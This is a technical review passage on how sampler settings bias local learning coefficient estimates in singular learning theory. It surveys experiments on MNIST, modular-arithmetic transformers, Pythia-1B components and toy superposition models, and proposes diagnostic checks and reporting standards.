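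Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) offer a Python library for larger networks, *DevInterp*, with one notebook for calibrating the settings and another for diagnostics. They warn that LLC estimation is "currently more of an art than a science" and that getting it to work reliably takes "some time and pain". Their short example takes nβ from a default function, which is convenient but makes it easy to forget that nβ determines the scale of the measurement.

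### Choosing settings because the curve looks right

Freedom to choose the sampler's settings creates a risk of circular reasoning. Suppose a researcher expects the LLC to jump when a network learns a new skill, tries many settings, and keeps those that show the jump. The resulting curve is poor evidence for the theory because the researcher used the theory to select it. If each of 25 settings had a 5 per cent chance of producing a convincing jump by accident, and these chances were independent, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one did so. Neighbouring settings tend to give similar curves, which would lower this figure but not remove the problem.

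Carroll and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing settings mainly for their insensitivity to ε, a criterion that does not involve the result they hoped to find. They use the same settings everywhere. They accept that some checkpoints may not have converged, but argue that consistent settings allow a fair comparison.

This works when the error is similar at every checkpoint, but it can fail when the curvature changes during training. Suppose a network has 1,000 quadratic directions whose curvature falls from 1 to 0.1 between two checkpoints. The true coefficient is 500 both times, but at Carroll and colleagues' settings the estimate would fall from about 495 to 192. The problem would be visible in the trace, which would drift by about 26 per cent at the second checkpoint. If a strong spring caused the error instead, the trace could be flat at both checkpoints.

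Something like this happened in Shirodkar and Narayanan's linear networks. With fixed settings, the estimates rose by about 37 per cent as the width grew from 32 to 128, although the exact coefficient stayed at 200.

The unconverged checkpoints may also be the most important. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, they were mainly the final checkpoints of networks trained on few tasks. Those networks represent the memorising solution, whose complexity Carroll and colleagues expect to increase with the number of tasks. If the traces were still rising, the estimates for these networks were too small, which would exaggerate the predicted increase.

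Tuning each experiment separately makes comparisons harder still. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tuned ε, γ and the number of steps for numerical stability. Two of its experiments used the same γ and number of steps, but ε was 10⁻³ in one and 10⁻⁵ in the other. The sampler's variance along a flat direction would be more than 40 times larger in the first, so a difference between their estimates could come from how far the sampler explored. The paper does publish the settings for every experiment.

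The fair-comparison argument is stronger when researchers fix several settings in advance and report the results for all of them. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* declared one main localisation width and then checked three others on five training runs. Its variance-based estimate fell early in training and rose again later in 19 of the 20 combinations of width and run. The direction of change was therefore robust to the choice of width, but the estimate in the middle of training varied from 65 to 840 across the widths.

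### Matching checks to biases

| Source of bias | Most useful check | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| nβ too low for the intended scale | Repeat at several values of nβ | The landscape may change at a finer scale than any of them reach |
| Spring outweighs curvature | Lower γ and lengthen the chain | Nothing changes if the chain is too short to feel the weaker spring |
| Steps too long | Halve ε and double the number of steps | Gradient noise falls at the same time |
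| Minibatch gradient noise | Increase the batch size at the same ε | The noise may still be large if nβ is high |
| Chain too short | Run ten times longer, and check drift and split R-hat | Very soft directions add too little per step to notice |
| Chain leaves the region around w* | Look for drops in the trace and negative estimates | A chain that leaves partway through can give a plausible average |
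| Error in the baseline L(w*) | Measure it again on the full dataset | Chains that share a baseline agree with one another |
| Biased preconditioner | Compare with plain SGLD or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | The other sampler may not have converged |

A reader can apply these checks only if the paper gives enough detail. At a minimum, it should report:

- the update equation with ε, nβ, γ and the batch size, since definitions of the step size differ by a factor of two between papers
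- the sampler, any preconditioner constants, the number of chains, their length and the burn-in
- the data used to measure L(w*)
- every setting tried, the checkpoints used for calibration and the rule for choosing between settings
- loss traces and split R-hat for the worst checkpoints as well as typical ones
- the number of runs that diverged, gave negative estimates or were left out for other reasons
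- the main comparison repeated with ε, nβ and γ each halved and doubled

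## Whether different settings reveal different structure in the network

The usual checks can show that an estimate is reliable at one group of settings. They can't show that a different estimate at other settings gives new information about the network. For that, the change between settings should pass four tests:

- It appears again in new chains and in networks trained from other random seeds.
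- Theory predicts its direction, or the scale at which it happens, before anyone runs the sweep.
- A different sampler finds the same change at the same nβ and γ.
- It matches something measured without the sampler, such as the effect of removing a component or retraining on different data.

The match with an outside measurement matters most, because chains and samplers can all agree on an artifact. For instance, the false shelf that a fixed spring produced from two curvatures would appear in every chain and with every sampler.

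Changing the sampler also distinguishes the effects of deliberate sweeps from accidental bias. Sweeping nβ or γ changes the exact posterior average, so any accurate sampler should show the same change. Errors from the step size, minibatches and short chains disappear as the sampler improves. Such an error could still be informative if it repeated reliably and predicted something that the exact average did not.

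### Per-example estimates on mislabelled digits

One of the most direct claims that temperature reveals different structure comes from 2025 work on grouping inputs by their loss traces. The author also conjectured that unconverged traces cover a range of temperatures. The author first tried the method on a two-layer classifier with 256 hidden units, trained on MNIST digits with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The network learned the wrong labels almost perfectly, so it must have memorised them.

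For each input, the author multiplied the average rise in that input's loss by nβ to get a per-example LLC. The ordinary estimate is the average of these values over the dataset. Mislabelled images had clearly higher values than normal ones. In a companion test on ordinary MNIST, an image's loss at the trained weights did not predict its per-example LLC, so the method was not just picking out images with high loss.

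A linear model given the full traces identified mislabelled images with an accuracy above 95 per cent, and 96 per cent of the images it flagged were mislabelled. These figures may overstate how well it finds mislabelled images. If only a tenth of the test images were mislabelled, the model could have reached both figures while missing almost half of the mislabelled ones.

The author knew which labels were wrong, so this success was checked against independent information. But it concerns differences between inputs, not between temperatures. Sharpness might also explain it. A memorised image probably sits close to the network's decision boundary, where a small change in the weights raises its loss quickly, and the author did not compare the per-example LLC with per-example curvature. The clustering experiment also compared mislabelled training images with normal test images, but correctly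 labelled training images would have been a better control because the network had been trained on those too.

In a control using the untrained network, the traces already formed tight clusters by digit. The author attributes this to random changes to the weights, which raise the output for one digit or another and so move the loss of every image with that label at once. A cluster is therefore evidence of learned structure only if an untrained network doesn't produce it. The cluster of mislabelled images meets this condition because it separated from the others during training.

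Temperature changed the traces. At high temperatures, the traces of mislabelled and normal images looked similar. At lower temperatures, the losses of mislabelled images became more uniform, while those of normal images became sparse and spiky.

### Two arithmetic tasks in one transformer

The author then trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 10 and multiply modulo 29. Every input had the same number and type of tokens, and the author duplicated addition examples so that the 841 possible multiplications would not outweigh the 100 additions. Each chain ran for 1,000 steps. The author turned the traces into a two-dimensional map and labelled the clusters by inspection.

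The two tasks separated at both temperatures the author examined closely, but the groups within them changed. At one temperature, multiplication split according to whether a number was zero, how many digits it had and the range of the answer. At the other, addition had the finer groups. The per-example LLCs, laid out as a multiplication table, also changed, from no strong pattern at high temperature to spirals of low values at lower temperatures.

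This is hard to compare with theory because the direction of the change is unclear. The author gives two opposite accounts of which task splits at high temperature. The author also defines temperature as 1/β, but then explains the results as if a high temperature restricted the sampler to damaging the least efficient circuits, which is what a high nβ would do. In theory, noise should destroy inefficient circuits first as the temperature rises, so reading the axis backwards reverses the prediction.

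Changing nβ also changes the sampler's errors. At a fixed step size and batch size, and with a weak spring, doubling nβ doubles εκ, quadruples the relative gradient noise r and halves the time each quadratic direction takes to settle. Any of these changes could rearrange the clusters. The author did not repeat the sweep with another sampler, and left testing whether the spirals change from run to run for future work.

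Multiplications with answers below 10 grouped with the additions at every temperature, and the author suggests that the two tasks share some circuitry. But the grouping may instead come from shared output tokens, since addition modulo 10 also gives only answers from 0 to 9. The untrained digit classifier shows that a shared output can be enough to produce a cluster. Running the same analysis on an untrained transformer would help decide between the two explanations.

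*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment of this kind. It used a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with a separate input vocabulary for each task. The experiment measured the covariance between the losses on every pair of inputs. If two tasks depend on separate weights, theory predicts zero covariance between them. The covariances between tasks were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger. A shared drift in unconverged chains would have raised both sets of covariances.

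Adam and colleagues also applied the method to an image classifier. The groups it found matched WordNet, an independent hierarchy of word meanings, and no coherent structure appeared before training. This is good evidence for the method at one choice of settings. The results depend on those settings, particularly γ, and Adam and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, not as a way of finding more structure.

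### Loss fluctuations at a controlled temperature

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of temperature much better. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 883 weights to sort 300 random points into three randomly assigned classes. They then ran Langevin dynamics from the minimum with full gradients and no spring, so the injected noise was the only source of randomness.

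In SGLD notation, their temperature T is 1/(nβ) and their learning rate η is εnβ/2. Changing T at fixed η has the advantage of leaving the finite-step error unchanged for a direction of given curvature. Sweeping nβ at fixed ε changes η, and therefore changes this error.

At each temperature, the loss followed a Gamma distribution, with density proportional to

L^(α−1) · e^(−L/T)

The average loss under this distribution is αT, so the shape parameter α equals the LLC estimate. α was between about 10 and 30, whereas a nondegenerate minimum would give 441.5. Jules and colleagues interpret 2α as the number of stiff directions. On that interpretation, there were about 20 to 60 stiff directions, and the number fell slightly as the temperature rose.

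Any landscape with V(t) ∝ t^λ, including one with degenerate directions, gives a Gamma distribution with α = λ, so the Gamma fit does not prove that these directions are quadratic.

At low temperatures, the average loss did not depend on the learning rate η, which is good evidence that the measurements reflected the temperature and not the step size. At high temperatures, the results began to depend on η. At T = 5×10⁻⁵ and η = 0.01, the loss jumped by orders of magnitude within a few steps. Smaller steps removed the jumps, but the loss still drifted. These problems began when nβ fell to about 20,000. The conventional choice based on Watanabe's theorem, n/log n, is only 53 for 300 examples, which corresponds to a much higher temperature than those in the reliable range.

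The curvature changed far more than α did. Across four orders of magnitude, the Hessian eigenvalues at the sampled points grew in proportion to T, and the autocorrelation time of the loss shrank as 1/T. In a quadratic landscape, neither would depend on temperature. Jules and colleagues explain this by the shape of the cross-entropy loss, which rises exponentially as the decision boundary approaches a training point. A hotter chain reaches higher losses, where this rise is steeper. Chains at different temperatures can therefore give similar estimates while sampling very different parts of the landscape.

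The slight fall in α can also happen without a circuit disappearing. For example, if a network has one weight w ≥ −20 and loss e^w, the exact estimate falls from 0.13 at nβ = 100,000 to 0.08 at nβ = 1,000, although the landscape has only one wall at either temperature.

Jules and colleagues found a possible link between α and the training data. At each temperature, α was close to the effective number of training points contributing to the loss, which fits their picture that a few points hold the decision boundary in place. This check is only partly independent, because both numbers come from the same sampled losses and would agree automatically if each point's loss were usually near zero and occasionally large. (The paper calls α twice the number of stiff directions, but by its own definition α is half that number.)

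Temperature can also affect how well sampled networks perform. Zambon and colleagues found that networks sampled at intermediate temperatures generalised best, about as well as networks trained in the ordinary way. Performance on new data is measured independently of the LLC, but a difference in performance does not identify which structure changed.

### Settings that predict the effect of retraining

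In their small linear network, Lee and colleagues could judge the settings against an unusually good standard, the effect of retraining without each example. They varied β from 10 to 10,000, γ from 0.01 to a million, and ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻².

The correlation with retraining changed smoothly over this range. It was generally highest when γ was high and ε was low, while β mattered less. The strong spring created by a high γ may explain why. When the spring dominates, every weight has a variance of about 1/γ around its trained value, and the covariance between two losses is roughly the dot product of their gradients divided by γ. This expression does not contain β, and the constant factor 1/γ does not affect a correlation. So at the best settings, the sampler may mostly have measured how similar the gradients were, which one can calculate without running a chain.

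Lee and colleagues tried nβ at 256 and 1,024 and γ at 500 and 1,000 on the language model Pythia-14M, and the overall pattern of influence hardly changed. This is reassuring, but they tested a narrow range, in which the ratio nβ/γ varied only eightfold.

Estimates at a single setting can also predict what a network will learn. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities, which measure how the average loss around a solution responds when the training data shift towards a particular example. They studied transformers that classify sequences of brackets. A network could fit the training data equally well by checking that the brackets nest correctly or by checking only that there are as many opening as closing brackets.

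Wang and Murfet looked for examples that should raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, then trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset. On test sequences that distinguish the rules, networks trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.31, where 1 means they follow the nesting rule. Adding examples that were hard for the nesting rule lowered the average to 0.004. Adding examples chosen to be hard for the counting rule raised it to 0.50.

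The examples chosen to raise the LLC for the counting networks lowered it in all the networks, and most of all in the nesting networks. The relative change still favoured nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for their linear approximation to hold.

Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500 for this task, so a quadratic direction with a curvature of 5 contributes only half of what it should. An estimate can apparently be useful without being close to λ. But they did not compare settings, so their results don't show that other settings would have revealed different structure.

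Other recent papers treat the settings similarly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports one choice of settings for the model Gemma 2 9B, nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) sweeps ε, nβ and γ across several checkpoints, but only to find values at which the loss traces level off and separate chains agree. It leaves the robustness of that choice to future work.

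### A grid of temperatures and radii in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* provides the best evidence that different settings measure different things. It examines the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in training. For each component, it compares the geometry of the loss with how removing that component affects the model's bracket matching. Experiments that did not use the geometry had already identified 26 of the components as the circuit for this task.

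The study varies the temperature together with the radius within which the weights can move, which corresponds to 1/√γ. When the ratio nβ/γ is low, the estimate is proportional to total curvature, as the localisation formula predicts. The proportionality begins to fail at a ratio of about 100, in units where each weight is measured relative to the typical size of its neighbours. At a ratio of a million, the estimate is a median of 4 per cent of the value predicted from total curvature alone, because it has become a count of stiff directions.

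Changes in a component's total curvature from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, since it was still 0.50 when each component's curvature was compared with the median effect across all components. The count was more specific to individual components, because its correlation was 0.40 with the component's own effect and only 0.13 with the median effect.

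But the count did not reveal the bracket circuit. Its correlation was 0.09 for the 26 circuit components and 0.47 for the rest. The study attributes this to circuit components becoming more important by growing along directions that were already stiff, which raises the total curvature but not the count.

This result passes more of the tests than any other. Theory predicts the change from total curvature to a count, and removing components provides an outside measurement. A second batch of inputs reproduced the results for total curvature. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the ranking of components at the final checkpoint matched the removal effects much less well on natural text (correlation 0.16) than on artificial brackets (0.64).

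The main comparison did not need a sampler, because the count came from applying the localisation formula to the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. A related curvature measure, taken with respect to the size of a component's output, correlated at 0.97 with changes in the removal effect. That measure is far better than any LLC estimate in the study for finding which components matter.

### A large drift without a phase transition

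In 2026 a forum author tested the opposite possibility, that the LLC changes when no new structure forms. The test used the toy model of superposition that Chen and colleagues had studied. In the usual account, the effective rank of the model's weights, a measure of how many dimensions they use, jumps from about 1.81 to 2 during training.

Only about a quarter of 20 training runs showed this clean jump. In those runs, the estimated LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. The author then varied the sparsity of the data, meaning how often each feature is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two features and has no such transition, yet the estimated LLC drifted about three times as much during training as at the standard sparsity of 0.7.

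The sampler settings could account for much of that difference. At a sparsity of 0.3, each feature is active in 70 per cent of examples, compared with 30 per cent at 0.7. For the same weights, the loss curvature from single features is therefore about 2.3 times as large at 0.3 as at 0.7, and the curvature from pairs of features active together is about 5.4 times as large. If a strong spring or a short chain makes the estimate proportional to curvature, the same settings could produce a threefold difference even if the degeneracy is equal.

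An easy test of this explanation is to repeat the sweep at several values of nβ/γ, using full gradients. With a weak spring and chains long enough to settle, multiplying the curvature by a constant no longer matters, so the excess drift should shrink. If it does not, the sampler settings are not the main cause.

Defenders of the LLC can also reply that a network without a sudden transition is still learning, and that the true coefficient can change as the weights for its two features settle. A large drift at a sparsity of 0.3 would then be correct, and it would be wrong to expect the LLC to stay constant unless a jump occurs.

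If the settings caused the drift, comparisons between datasets at fixed settings are unreliable. If ordinary learning caused it, a change in the LLC is not enough to show that a circuit has formed. The author's recommendation to use the LLC alongside other measures, such as the effective rank, holds in either case.

### Deliberate sweeps and accidental bias

The table compares the four experiments that varied the settings and looked at more than numerical stability.

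| Experiment | Repeats across runs | Follows a predicted scale | Survives a change of sampler | Matches an outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and arithmetic traces, by temperature | Unknown | Direction unclear | Untested | At single temperatures only |
| Small classifier on random points, by temperature | Yes | Partly: average loss, but not curvature | Only a change of step size | Partly: points near the boundary |
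| Influence in a linear network, by β, γ and ε | Smooth across settings | No prediction | Untested for influence | Yes: retraining |
| Pythia-1B components, by nβ/γ | On new inputs, for total curvature | Yes | Partly: formula and samples agree at low ratios | Yes: removing components |

All four are mainly about deliberate changes to the sampled distribution. Together they support the modest claim that changing nβ/γ changes what the estimate measures, and that at least one such change tracks something real about a network's components. The stronger claim, that each temperature reveals a different set of circuits, rests mostly on the arithmetic transformer, where the evidence is weakest.

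There is much less evidence that accidental bias is informative. Jules and colleagues stopped interpreting their results where the step size began to affect them. Hitchcock and Hoogland checked whether estimates for their attention head agreed across step sizes, and treated disagreement as a fault.

The Pythia-1B study contains one hint in the other direction. Its ordinary SGLD chains moved each weight by several times its typical size, far outside the region where the model's predictions stay the same. The resulting estimates correlated at 0.46 with the growth of one internal variable, the distance back to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the local measurements tracked. But the estimates mostly followed a trend shared across the whole model, so they and the variable may only have grown over the same period of training. The chains could also have travelled that far because the pull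 toward their starting weights was weak, in which case even a perfect sampler would give similar values.

A direct test would run SGLD and an accurate reference sampler on the same components, at the same nβ and γ, and check whether the difference between their estimates predicts the effect of removing a component. The test should control for the reference estimate, total curvature and the variance of the per-example gradients. It should control for the last two because the formulas for step size and minibatch noise already predict that the difference will depend on them, and measuring them doesn't require a biased sampler.
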